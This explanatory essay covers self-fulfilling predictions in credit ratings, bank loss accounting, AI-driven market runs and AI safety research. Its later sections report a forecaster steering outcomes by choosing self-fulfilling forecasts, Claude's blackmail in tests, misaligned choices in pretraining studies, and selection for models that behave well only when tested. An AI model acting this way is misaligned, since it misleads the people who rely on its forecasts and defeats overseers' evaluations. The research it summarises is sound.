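Suppose a company earns 10 a year and owes interest of 6 with a high rating or 11 with a low one. It can pay comfortably with the high rating but defaults with the low one. Either rating will turn out to be accurate, so an agency that cares only about accuracy has no reason to choose the one that avoids the default.

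Manso (2011), in *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings*, models a company whose owners choose when to stop paying its debts and a rating agency that tries to report the chance of default correctly. Tougher ratings increase the company's interest bill, so the owners default sooner, which justifies the tougher ratings. Several sets of ratings can therefore be accurate. Manso calls the set that leads to the fewest defaults "soft" and the set that leads to the most "tough". In one numerical example, expected bankruptcy costs are close to zero under the soft ratings and about 10% of the company's asset value under the tough ones.

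The example assumes that the company's earnings tend to return to a long-run average. Manso finds only one possible outcome under another standard assumption, that shocks to earnings are permanent. There is also only one outcome if the interest rate is fixed, because the rating then doesn't affect what the company pays.

Small shocks can cause large downgrades when several outcomes are possible. In the invented example, suppose the agency gives the high rating only if earnings are at least 1.5 times the interest bill. A company that earns 9.1 and owes 6 in interest qualifies. If its earnings slip to 8.9, it loses the high rating, its interest rises to 11, and it defaults. Rating agencies call this a "credit cliff".

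Rating agencies have struggled with this circularity. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Standard & Poor's explained why it did not usually count rating triggers against a company: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". It later accepted that ratings could reflect the danger from triggers. Moody's began testing whether companies could survive if their triggers went off. Manso argues that a company can fail such a test and still deserve a high rating, since it may be safe as long as no agency downgrades it.

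Competition between agencies can increase defaults. If a loan's interest rate depends on the lower of two ratings, one agency can adopt the tough standard, cause the extra defaults, and make its rival look inaccurate. In Manso's model, only the tough outcome is then possible, whereas only the soft outcome is possible if the rate depends on the higher rating. Of 50 loan contracts in one sample that Manso cites, 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest, and eight an average.

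Manso proposes that companies pay agencies a small continuing fee that ends if the company defaults. The agency would still put accuracy first, but it would choose the soft outcome when more than one rating could be accurate. With larger fees, companies could end up buying undeserved ratings. Manso cites evidence that agencies favoured the largest issuers of mortgage-backed securities, who brought them a lot of business.

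The outcomes are theoretical, but there is empirical evidence that ratings affect borrowing costs. In 1982, Moody's divided its rating classes more finely, so an A-rated company became A1, A2 or A3. Yields fell on bonds that received the better labels and rose on those that received the worse ones.

### Better ratings for the same borrowers

Banks can also respond to costly ratings by changing them. This weakens the link between ratings and lending, at least for a while, but it may leave banks with larger losses to report in a recession.

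After the 2008 crisis, regulators thought banks had recognised losses on loans too late. A new accounting standard, IFRS 9, therefore requires banks to set money aside for losses they expect. At first they must cover only losses expected over the next 12 months. If a loan's credit risk rises significantly, it moves to "stage 2", and the bank must cover expected losses over the rest of the loan's life. On average, this multiplies the amount set aside by about eight.

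In *Limitations of Implementing an Expected Credit Loss Model*, Bischof, Haselmann and colleagues (2022) compared German banks that had to adopt the standard with banks that did not, using companies that borrowed from both. As the new rules came in, the affected banks became 7.27 percentage points less likely than the others to put a loan to the same company in stage 2. This difference equaled about half of the affected banks' earlier stage 2 loans and reduced the intended increase in loss provisions by about 24%.

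The differences were largest around the investment-grade cut-off, where a slightly worse rating would move a loan into stage 2, and got smaller with distance from it. They were also larger for loans with longer terms, where a downgrade would cost more, and smaller at well-capitalised banks, which could better afford a downgrade. The affected banks might have had better information about these companies, but this pattern is hard to explain unless they were adjusting ratings to avoid the cost.

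This is a clear case of Goodhart's law, although the banks also changed their lending. They were 11.2 percentage points more likely than unaffected banks to end relationships with borrowers who were still in stage 1 but at high risk of a downgrade. Bischof and colleagues think this offset some of the harm from the overly favorable ratings, since it left the banks with fewer risky loans.

The net effect on the credit cycle is uncertain. Banks that reduce risk early should lose less in a recession, but banks that hide risk will have to recognise the hidden losses, along with any new ones, when borrowers start missing payments. They may then have to cut lending more sharply than if they had rated risk honestly.

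### How AI could make runs faster

AI could strengthen these loops if it makes financial firms react faster or in more similar ways. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) explores this with a mathematical model that uses no trading data, so its conclusions depend on its assumptions.

In the model, investors decide whether to stay in a market or run, for example by selling their assets. A crisis occurs if too many of them run. Staying costs c and pays b if there is no crisis, while running pays nothing. Each investor has an imperfect signal of how much selling the system can withstand.

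An investor on the borderline between staying and running thinks the share of others who will run is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. If the system can withstand 40% of investors running, this investor sees a 40% chance of no crisis. With c = 4 and b = 10, the expected gain from staying is 0.4 × 10 − 4, which is zero. The critical level is therefore c/b, or 40%. A system that can withstand only 35% running would survive if everyone stayed, but with precise enough signals everyone runs and it collapses.

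Danielsson and Uthemann first assume that AI gives investors more precise information. The critical level stays at 40%, but investors behave more uniformly on either side of it. Almost everyone stays just above that level and runs just below it. The market is therefore calmer until a small fall past that level causes a sudden run.

The second premise is that AI systems rely on similar data and methods, so investors share more information relative to what each knows privately. If the shared information is precise enough, the same conditions can lead to either a general run or general calm, and a public signal can tip investors from one to the other without any communication between them. In simulations by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, pricing algorithms that received the same market prices learned to keep prices high without any agreement to collude.

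The third premise is speed. Suppose human investors who try to run get out in time with probability p, while AI investors always do. If AI investors make up a share μ of the market, the critical level becomes

θ* = (c/b)[(1 − μ)p + μ].

With c/b at 40% and p at 50%, a market with only human investors collapses only if it cannot withstand 20% of them getting out. If half the investors use AI, the threshold is 30%, and if all of them do, it is 40%. In this model, slow investors make the system safer because many of their attempts to get out fail.

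The third premise is therefore about fast withdrawals, and any technology that let humans run as quickly would have the same effect. The first two premises have opposite effects, because better private information makes a common signal less likely to coordinate a run, while more common information makes it more likely. The model doesn't determine which effect is larger, because that depends on how similar real firms' systems are and how much each firm knows that others don't.

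Danielsson and Uthemann also assume, outside their equations, that AI will be least reliable in a crisis because each crisis differs from those in the historical data. Firms may come to trust AI because it works well in ordinary times, and then depend on it in a crisis. Better models could reduce this concern but would probably increase the concern about speed.

### When everyone uses the same model

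Computer scientists call the widespread use of one algorithm or a few similar ones "algorithmic monoculture". Suppose three lenders each reject 10% of applicants who would repay. If their mistakes are independent, all three will reject only one such applicant in 1,000. If they use the same score, all three will reject one in ten, even though no lender has become less accurate.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved in 2021 that a group of firms can make worse decisions overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own judgement. This can happen without an unexpected shock. In a market, shared errors also make firms buy or sell at the same time.

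Finance had some of this uniformity before the recent advances in AI. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific committee, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) note that four providers of risk-management systems have more than half the market. They worry that dependence on a few AI models could make firms' reactions more alike. They rank this third among the features of AI that could increase systemic risk, behind the difficulty of monitoring AI systems and the small number of companies that supply them, but ahead of speed, which ranks fifth.

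Using different suppliers may not prevent monoculture. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that firms with their own models often buy data from the same vendors, such as Bloomberg and S&P Global, and have to meet the same regulatory data requirements. But firms that use the same model can still act differently if they give it different goals and limits. In the value-at-risk example, a pension fund that used the same volatility forecast but had no borrowing and no value-at-risk limit could buy what the trading firms were selling.

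### What markets have shown so far

Automated traders have already helped cause sudden crashes. On 6 May 2010, futures on the S&P 500 share index fell sharply and recovered within the day. Danielsson and Uthemann cite evidence that simple trading algorithms contributed by withdrawing from the market at the same time. Cecchetti and colleagues say that such flash crashes have so far done limited damage because prices recovered quickly and few institutions suffered.

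There is little sign yet that newer AI has made markets move together. ShareCafe reported that the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, had found limited empirical evidence that AI-driven correlations affect market outcomes. The effect may be small, or the conditions that would reveal it may not have occurred. Danielsson and Uthemann's model predicts calmer markets between crises, so a quiet period isn't evidence against it.

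Firms use AI for decisions where it would matter if many firms reacted the same way. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a June 2026 consultation report, lists high-frequency trading, portfolio optimisation and volatility forecasting among current uses. Banks use AI in credit risk but are more cautious about using it for core financial decisions with customers. These uses show that AI could make firms' decisions more alike, but not that it has. To test this, researchers would need to compare firms' trades before and after they adopted similar models, ideally including some days of severe stress.

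### How AI could steady markets

AI might also reduce endogenous risk. With better information, fewer investors would run from a system that was sound, and AI traders could absorb small shocks by buying when others panicked. Danielsson and Uthemann cite research showing that algorithmic trading generally makes it easier to buy and sell in normal conditions, although high-frequency traders struggle when several assets suffer shocks at once.

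Cecchetti and colleagues reject the view that AI could make markets more efficient by processing information better than humans do, because they say it assumes perfect markets. Their objection doesn't seem to hold in general, since better information can help in imperfect markets too. They do accept that AI may help firms explore scenarios and estimate the risk of rare events.

But a better forecast doesn't help a firm that has to sell. In the value-at-risk example, a firm whose limit fell to 143 would have to sell even if it knew that forced sales had raised volatility and that prices would soon recover. AI is more likely to stabilise markets if the firms that use it have spare capital and are free to act on its forecasts.

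### Remedies and their costs

Regulators could return to fixed capital charges, which don't rise in a recession. But a bank would then need the same capital for a safe company loan as for a risky one, and could earn more by choosing the risky one. Repullo and Suarez, in *The Procyclical Effects of Bank Capital Regulation*, compare the alternatives in a model of bank lending. They find that Basel II is much more procyclical than the older Basel I rules but makes banks safer. In their model, Basel II does better overall unless bank failures cost society little.

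Through-the-cycle ratings keep the link between risk and capital but estimate a borrower's average risk over good and bad years. Suppose a group of borrowers has a default rate of 1% in four years out of five and 6% in the fifth, a recession year. A rating based on current conditions would move between 1% and 6%, while a through-the-cycle rating would stay at 2%, which would keep the bank's capital charge steady too.

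However, the 2% rating is poorly calibrated in any single year. It is twice the actual default rate in good years and a third of it in the recession, so a bank that used it to set interest rates would misprice its loans. The rating is also hard to check, because a supervisor might need a decade of data to tell whether 2% was right. The German evidence on loan-loss rules suggests that banks would take advantage of this by choosing numbers that suit them.

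A countercyclical buffer changes how much capital regulators require without changing the ratings. Regulators demand extra capital in good times and release banks from that requirement in bad times. Suppose a bank with capital of 10 faces a basic charge of 8% and a buffer of 2%, so it can lend 100. In a recession it loses 1 of its capital and its basic charge rises to 8.5%. If the buffer stayed in place, the bank could lend only 86. If the regulator releases the buffer, the bank can lend up to 106 and doesn't have to cut its lending. The drawback is that in good times the bank can lend only 100, when it could lend 125 without the buffer.

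Some evidence for this approach comes from Spain, where rules required banks to build up provisions in good years. Behn and colleagues cite research by Gabriel Jiménez and others showing that lower requirements in bad times helped banks keep lending. But Behn and colleagues question whether a countercyclical buffer would have helped against a shock as sudden and severe as the one in 2008. Regulators can release only the capital that banks have already built up, and they have to recognise a boom in time to require it.

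Faster markets may leave regulators less time to decide. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore propose that central banks commit in advance to supplying money automatically when prices fall by a set amount. In their model, this could prevent a run that would be profitable only if prices fell further. The commitment would probably also lead to more risk-taking beforehand, since, as Cecchetti and colleagues explain, public safety nets already encourage financial firms to take more risk than is good for society.

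The FSB's approach relies more on firms' own management. Its consultation proposed 12 voluntary practices on matters such as board oversight, data quality, testing and dependence on outside suppliers. *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (Lai, 2026) reported the release of the final guidance in October. These practices could catch a faulty model, but they are less suited to endogenous risk, which arose in the value-at-risk example even though every firm had an accurate measure and followed its own rules.

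To find that kind of risk, a regulator has to study firms' reactions together. The Bank of England has run an exercise in which firms described how they would respond to a market shock, then responded again after learning what others would do. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest doing this through direct links between regulators' and firms' AI systems, which could repeat the process until the answers stopped changing. Regulators could then look for the fixed point before a real crisis reached it. But the result would be only as reliable as the answers, and a firm that would sell would have a reason to hide this if it expected the admission to bring tighter rules.

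## Whether a forecaster trained for accuracy will steer outcomes

An AI system whose forecasts millions of people read could face the same choice as Manso's rating agency, between two accurate forecasts that lead to very different outcomes. Some AI safety researchers also worry that training for accuracy could lead such a system to steer, that is, to choose forecasts for their effect on the outcome rather than their truth.

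A forecaster trained for accuracy may come to steer outcomes if three conditions hold: people react to its forecasts in ways that change the outcome, the developer rewards it for accuracy once the outcome is known, and some outcomes are easier to predict than others. A forecast that brings about a predictable outcome will then earn a better score than one that doesn't, so training may favour it.

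### Two accurate forecasts of a bank run

Suppose a widely read AI system publishes the risk that a certain bank will suffer a run next month. If it publishes 5%, depositors stay calm and the risk is 5%. If it publishes 95%, most of them hurry to withdraw their money and the risk is 95%. Both forecasts are calibrated, so their expected squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 in both cases. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer the forecast under which the bank will probably survive.

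The tie depends on the numbers chosen. If the bank were shakier and the lowest accurate forecast were 20%, that forecast would have an error of 0.16, more than three times the error of the 95% forecast. The forecaster would then score better by giving the 95% forecast, which makes a run likely. If the bank were sounder and the lowest accurate forecast were 1%, its error would be about 0.01, and it would score better than the forecast that leads to a run.

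A forecast can also score well by being slightly wrong. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which publishing a forecast of p makes the probability of a bank run p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). The forecast matches the resulting probability only at 10%, 60% and 90%.

| Published risk of a run | Actual risk | Expected squared error |
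| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A forecast of 100% has the lowest error because it causes so much panic that a run becomes almost certain, though it still overstates the danger. The 10% forecast is accurate and far better for depositors, but its error is two-thirds higher. The lender that minimised its error by announcing a 0% default rate also published a false figure, but that figure helped borrowers.

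### What training rewards

Many forecasts have almost no effect on their outcomes, so steering would gain the forecaster little. For yes-or-no outcomes scored by squared error, Oesterheld and colleagues prove a limit on the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the probability it produces. The gap is at most the forecast's distance from 50%, multiplied by how strongly the outcome reacts to the forecast. If each extra percentage point in the forecast moves the risk by at most a tenth of a point, the gap can't exceed five points. One forecaster among many probably has less influence than that, but a system that most bank depositors consult could have much more.

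Some outcomes are clearly easier to predict than others, but it's less clear that these are the bad ones. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that highly predictable worlds are generally not good ones, since living people are harder to predict than dead ones. But good outcomes can be just as predictable, so whether training for accuracy favors good or bad outcomes depends on which outcomes a forecast can bring about.

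The premise about rewards is the most doubtful, because developers usually train a system on records of the past. The system might receive news from March 2019 and predict the events of April. Its predictions cannot change what happened that April, so training does not reward steering. The same is true when developers retrain a deployed system on newer records. Those records may contain the effects of its earlier forecasts, but each round of training compares all the candidate forecasts with outcomes that have already happened.

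In the bank-run example, a published forecast of 50% leads to a risk of 47.6%. If the developer retrains on that result and repeats the process, the forecast falls until it settles at 10%. A forecast of 70% leads to a risk of 71.8%, and the same process raises the forecast to 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that this kind of training could be safer than rewarding the best overall score, because it leads to accurate forecasts without selecting among them for any goal. It could still leave depositors with the 90% forecast.

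Training rewards steering only if it compares forecasts by the outcomes that each one caused. Suppose a company runs ten versions of its system, each in a different region with weak banks. Five versions publish a 20% chance that a bank will fail, five publish 95%, and the forecasts cause banks to fail at those rates. At the end of the year, the company keeps the versions with the lowest error. These are the ones that published 95%, because nearly certain outcomes are easier to predict accurately. This selection doesn't require any version to plan or to have information about its own influence.

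Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists this sort of selection, whether by the training method or by competition between companies, as one way steering could arise. A system might also search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, or learn only from historical data and then behave differently once its forecasts have influence. Hudson's last possibility is that developers will build powerful models without gradient descent, the usual method, which adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its error.

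*The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story in Abram Demski's series *Partial Agency* (2019), is about this disagreement. A company is building a machine that will predict everything, and an intern objects that its answers will shape events. If any of several forecasts would come true once the machine gave it, something has to determine which one it gives. The retraining example suggests that the starting point of training could determine this, which would be arbitrary but wouldn't be steering. Whether this answers the intern's objection depends on how the machine learns.

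### Incentives that a new training method can reveal

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested how much the learning method matters. They say an incentive is present whenever some behaviour would improve a system's performance, and hidden if the system wouldn't learn that behaviour no matter how long it trained.

In one test, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. Whenever the program predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second is exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, a program that always predicts zero has an expected total error of 2 per round. A program that always predicts 0.51 for the first number and zero for the second has an expected total error of about 1.26.

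Ordinary gradient descent almost never led to the distorted prediction, because it adjusts the program only to the current round. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations, the programs often learned to make the distorted prediction, although the researchers hadn't changed the measure of accuracy.

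A system can also learn to exploit its influence without any competition between copies. In another test, a program chose between cooperating and defecting, and its reward depended partly on its own previous choice. Defecting earned half a point more immediately but reduced the next round's reward by a full point. The researchers trained the program to maximize only its immediate reward, so it should have learned to defect. With Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each choice from experience, it instead cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The program usually repeated its last choice, so most of its experience of cooperating came just after it had cooperated, when rewards were higher. A forecaster that publishes similar figures month after month might learn the same kind of correlation.

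Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site that predicts what visitors will click. Showing visitors an article made them more interested in similar ones, and visitors who disliked the selection came back less often. Population-based training improved the predictions sooner, but it also changed visitors' interests faster and further. Because the researchers built these reactions into the simulation, the results are evidence about training methods, not about real readers.

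Context swapping, the proposed remedy, keeps moving each program to a different copy of the environment, so that any benefit from its influence goes to another program. This greatly reduced the problem in the two simple tests but didn't work well on the simulated news site. It also requires more than one copy of the environment, which a forecaster of national events would not have.

### Language models as forecasters

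Language models learn largely from text that people wrote before the model existed, much like the system that predicted April 2019. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this gives only limited reassurance that a model won't steer outcomes. A model's forecasts never influenced its training text, so training didn't reward steering. But the text also contains no cases in which the model's forecast should have changed the outcome and didn't, so training didn't discourage the model from taking its influence into account either. How the model behaves once people read its forecasts depends on how it generalises, which the training data don't determine.

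A model built only to get its current answer right, and not to make later questions easier, could still have an incentive to give the 100% forecast of a bank run, because that forecast has the lowest error on the current question.

Human judgement may not do much to stop a forecaster from steering outcomes. Hubinger and colleagues describe a model whose forecast of a stock market fall leads investors to sell, which causes the fall. Investors would be better off if nobody sold, but each does better by selling before the others. If people acted only on forecasts of good outcomes, training for accuracy would favour predictable futures that merely look good.

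The programs that Krueger and colleagues tested were far simpler than a language model, so their results don't show how language models behave. A direct test would need questions with at least two accurate answers, such as 20% and 95% for the shaky bank. Researchers could tell a model in some trials that depositors will read its forecast, and in others that nobody will. If the model favoured the more predictable outcome only when told that depositors would read its forecast, that would suggest steering. If a question had only one accurate answer, a difference between the trials could just mean that the model had accounted for readers' reactions, as an honest forecaster should.

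### Changing the scoring rule

Developers could try to remove the incentive by scoring forecasts differently. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster can get the best expected score only by reporting its true estimate. Squared error and the logarithmic score that developers use to train language models are both strictly proper. But honest reporting is guaranteed to score best only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Chan (2022) showed in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that proper rules can reward manipulation when forecasts do affect outcomes. Chan also constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in one model of yes-or-no forecasts.

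Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule can favour an inaccurate forecast, as squared error did for the lender, even when only one forecast is accurate. They also ran 948 simulations with five possible outcomes, scored by squared error. On average, the best-scoring forecast was a distance of 0.10 from the probabilities it produced, about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another.

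For yes-or-no questions, a specially designed scoring rule can make this gap as small as a developer likes, but only by making precision matter far more at some probabilities than at others. If the outcome can react one for one to the forecast and the developer wants a gap below about 0.7 percentage points, the rule that Oesterheld and colleagues use would make precision about 130,000 times as important at a probability of two-thirds as at one-half. They prove that any rule with such a tight guarantee has a similar imbalance, and that no rule can make the gap arbitrarily small when there are three outcomes. When several forecasts would be accurate, their rule would also still favour either the highest or the lowest, so a developer who set it to favour the wrong one would get the bank run.

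Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, propose penalising only the error that comes from a wrong forecast, not the error that comes from an unpredictable outcome. In the bank-run example, the 100% forecast would receive a small penalty, while 10% and 90% would receive none. This removes the reward for making the world predictable, but it gives the forecaster no reason to prefer 10% to 90%. The developer also has to estimate the true probability from several outcomes under the same forecast, which is difficult because comparable bank runs are rare.

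### Forecasts that nobody reads

Another approach is to reward only forecasts that can't influence anyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, apply this to an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. Normally, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone, and an automated system rewards the oracle for accuracy once the outcome is known. This "counterfactual oracle" therefore does best by forecasting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. As *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains, this removes the incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies, because the reward no longer depends on what happens after people read the answer.

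The disadvantage is that the published forecasts can be wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when nobody read the forecast, but its published forecasts stayed wrong. If a company would have earned 6 and the network published 6, the company earned 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have been correct, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

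Predicting what would happen if nobody read the forecast can be an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that prevent themselves from coming true. If a city learns how many people a flood would kill if nobody prepared, it can prepare. Such a forecast is less useful to a bank depositor, who needs to know the risk of a run after other people have read the forecast.

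The erasures also have to actually happen. For an oracle to learn whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test the treatment while the oracle's answer stays hidden. If 1% of answers are erased, the oracle learns from only one question in 100. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that nobody may ask another oracle an erased question, because the first oracle's hidden answer would then have to account for how people react to the second oracle's answer.

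Hubinger and colleagues think this last problem is hard to contain. Even if people ignore a model's forecast, other AI systems may try to predict what it would have been and act on their prediction. They conclude that developers would probably have to ask the model about a world with no powerful AI systems. Such forecasts would become less relevant as AI spread.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose restricting an oracle to a short list of safe answers, such as "yes" and "no". This limits what the oracle could persuade people to do, but people do read these answers, and a "yes" might be enough to start a bank run.

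### Forecasters that compete

A forecaster can give a separate forecast for each possible response. Suppose a central bank asks how likely a failing bank is to survive under each of two rescue plans. If the forecasts affect the bank's survival only through the choice of plan, neither changes the probability it describes. But they can still influence which plan the central bank chooses.

Boeken and colleagues illustrate this with numbers adapted from Othman and Sandholm. In the rescue example, these would give the bank a 50% chance of survival under plan A and 25% under plan B. If the forecaster reports both figures correctly, the central bank chooses plan A and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for plan A, the central bank chooses plan B, which leaves the false figure untested and lowers the expected error to 0.19.

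Hudson proposes using two or more forecasters and scoring each on its accuracy minus the average accuracy of its rivals. The central bank uses the most favourable forecast it receives for each plan. If one forecaster reports a 20% risk for plan A and its rival correctly reports 50%, the central bank still chooses plan A. The expected error is 0.34 for the first forecaster and 0.25 for its rival, so the forecaster that understated the risk gets the lower expected score. If the central bank chose plan B, both could forecast more accurately, but neither would score higher relative to the other.

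Hudson proves that, if all the forecasters know the true probabilities, the central bank will choose the best plan in every equilibrium and receive accurate forecasts for it. In an equilibrium, no forecaster can improve its score by changing only its own forecasts. Only scoring rules that make one forecaster's gain another's loss can guarantee this result, unless the user specifies which outcomes are desirable. A developer who could specify that might reward good outcomes directly, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that this would produce an agent pursuing goals rather than a predictor.

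Hudson tested competitive scoring on small neural networks in an artificial setting with eight possible actions, and deliberately rewarded the networks during training for influencing which action was chosen. Without competition, the networks did well on the chosen actions but became less accurate across all eight, and the user's results stopped improving. With competition, both kinds of accuracy rose and the user's results kept improving. Competitive scoring also reduced steering in networks that had already learned to steer.

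The proofs do not cover forecasters with different information. If one forecaster knew more than its rival about plan B, it would expect to win under plan B and so have a reason to understate how well plan A would turn out. In Hudson's experiments, differences between two forecasts from the same network didn't lead to steering. But those differences came from randomly switching off parts of the network, so the experiments are a weak test of forecasters with different sources.

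The plans also have to be specific. If plan A doesn't say how much money the central bank will lend, a forecast can still influence the amount. Hudson shows that a user can deal with this by searching a long list of detailed plans, halving the list with each comparison, so a million plans would take about 20.

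## AI evaluations that change the models they test

AI developers also make predictions that can change what they predict. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and they use the result to predict how it will behave after release. If a model deceives users in 5% of trials, the developer might publish the finding, retrain the model or restrict what it can do. Any of these can change the model, its successors or its later record.

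Evaluations can affect AI models in four main ways. Text about the test may enter the training data of later models. Developers may keep the versions that score well and drop or retrain the others. A model may behave differently because it detects a test or expects a certain answer to earn a reward. A bad result may lead developers to add safeguards that prevent the predicted harm.

### What models read about AI

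During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a huge collection, much of it from the web. That collection includes news, research and fiction about AI systems that lie or resist being shut down. Post-training then teaches the model to act as an assistant. If pretraining has taught the model that AI assistants tend to misbehave, it may misbehave when acting as one. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A published evaluation could contribute to it by describing one model's misbehaviour in text that later models learn from.

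Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed mainly in their training text about AI. They trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most text about AI, which removed about 9% of the data. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The AI took the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's.

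The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI system designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the system's own. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 questions. The researchers held out the other 1,503, which came from textbook material, to see whether any effect carried over to new situations. The table shows the share of misaligned choices.

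| What the model read about AI | Related questions, before post-training | Held-out questions, before post-training | Related questions, after post-training | Held-out questions, after post-training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Misalignment documents added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Alignment documents added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

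The alignment documents had the largest effect, and most of it survived post-training. Removing text about AI also reduced misaligned choices, which suggests that ordinary web text makes models of this kind somewhat more misaligned. But the misalignment documents increased misaligned choices by only six percentage points on related questions and made no difference on the held-out ones.

All four models went through the same post-training, yet the one that had earlier been trained on extra documents about misalignment ended up less misaligned than the one trained only on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

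The timing of the documents seems to matter. When the researchers added misalignment documents only in the last 1% of training before post-training, the share of misaligned choices on related questions rose to 74%. It was still 46% after post-training, compared with 35% for ordinary text. Most web pages are probably spread through pretraining, which is closer to the case where the documents did no lasting harm. But a developer that saved recent AI research for the end could get the worse result.

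The test is crude. A coin toss would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the rates of 45% and 51%, though not the 74%, may come from models that can barely tell the two actions apart. The models were too small to carry out long tasks, so the researchers measured which action a model picked in a described situation, not what it would do in a real one. They had the resources for only one training run for each set of data, and some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. OLMo-3 7B, a public model of similar size with its own training data, made misaligned choices on 15% of the related questions after post-training, so other differences in training can matter about as much as the added documents.

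### Larger models and more realistic tests

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a larger model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. OpenAI trained one version on 230,000 alignment documents, another on 230,000 misalignment documents, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason through problems in subjects such as mathematics and coding, without any safety training.

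On the multiple-choice questions, the three versions ranked in the same order as in the earlier study, but their scores were closer together. On more realistic conversations, the two sets of documents had similar effects on most tests, and both versions did at least as well as the one trained on neither set. When the models used tools to carry out tasks as agents, there was no significant difference on average. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment may make the subject more salient to a model, however the AI in those documents behaves.

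These results complicate Anthropic's explanation of why its model Claude resorted to blackmail in some tests. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company believes the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. On the blackmail test in OpenAI's experiment, the version given alignment documents did better than the version given misalignment documents, as this explanation would predict. But the version given misalignment documents did no worse than the one given neither kind. The two companies' models differ, so Anthropic could still be right about Claude.

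In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, the Google DeepMind researcher Alexander Turner says self-fulfilling misalignment is still "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is probably real. He points out that many failures observed in models closely match ones people had already described online. The match could also arise because the writers predicted well, or because evaluators who had read the same posts designed tests to look for those failures.

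Science fiction in training data may affect models less than evaluation reports do. Tice and colleagues also tried adding fiction about well-behaved AI, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, but it worked much less well than documents about specific high-stakes choices. Evaluation reports resemble those documents more than novels do. However, no experiment has yet tested the effect of adding or removing evaluation reports alone.

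### Choosing the models that pass

Developers make many versions of a model and build on the ones that do well on tests. This can favour versions that pass the tests over versions that behave well, even if none of them was trained on text about the tests.

Suppose 10% of a developer's model versions behave well only on the test and always pass it. The other 90% behave well everywhere but fail one test in ten by accident. If the developer discards the failures and builds the next generation from the rest, the share that behaves well only on the test rises to 11%. After 20 generations it is about 48%. Meanwhile, the average pass rate rises from 91% to 95%, so the developer's records show steady improvement.

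*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) studies this process with populations of simulated models. Each model has a set of "beliefs", and each belief has two numbers, one for how good it looks on the test and one for how much good it does in the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it looks good but does harm. Models with higher test scores leave more copies in the next generation.

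If the two numbers are unrelated, a quarter of beliefs should be deceptive at the start. In the simulation, selection raised this share to about 35%. When the numbers were more closely related, fewer beliefs were deceptive at the end, but the final test scores were about the same. An evaluator who saw only the scores therefore could not have told which populations had more deceptive beliefs.

Eicher then tried improving the tests. Making them better at detecting harmful beliefs reduced the deceptive share by about four percentage points but lowered test scores, which a company might not accept. Changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs made the models slightly worse for the world on average. Combining both methods with random changes to the models between generations reduced the deceptive share by about nine points without lowering test scores.

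The simulation contains no real AI models. Its beliefs are independent of one another and mostly keep fixed values, and by assumption, test scores decide which models leave descendants. It shows what such selection could do, but it is not evidence of how strongly developers select in practice.

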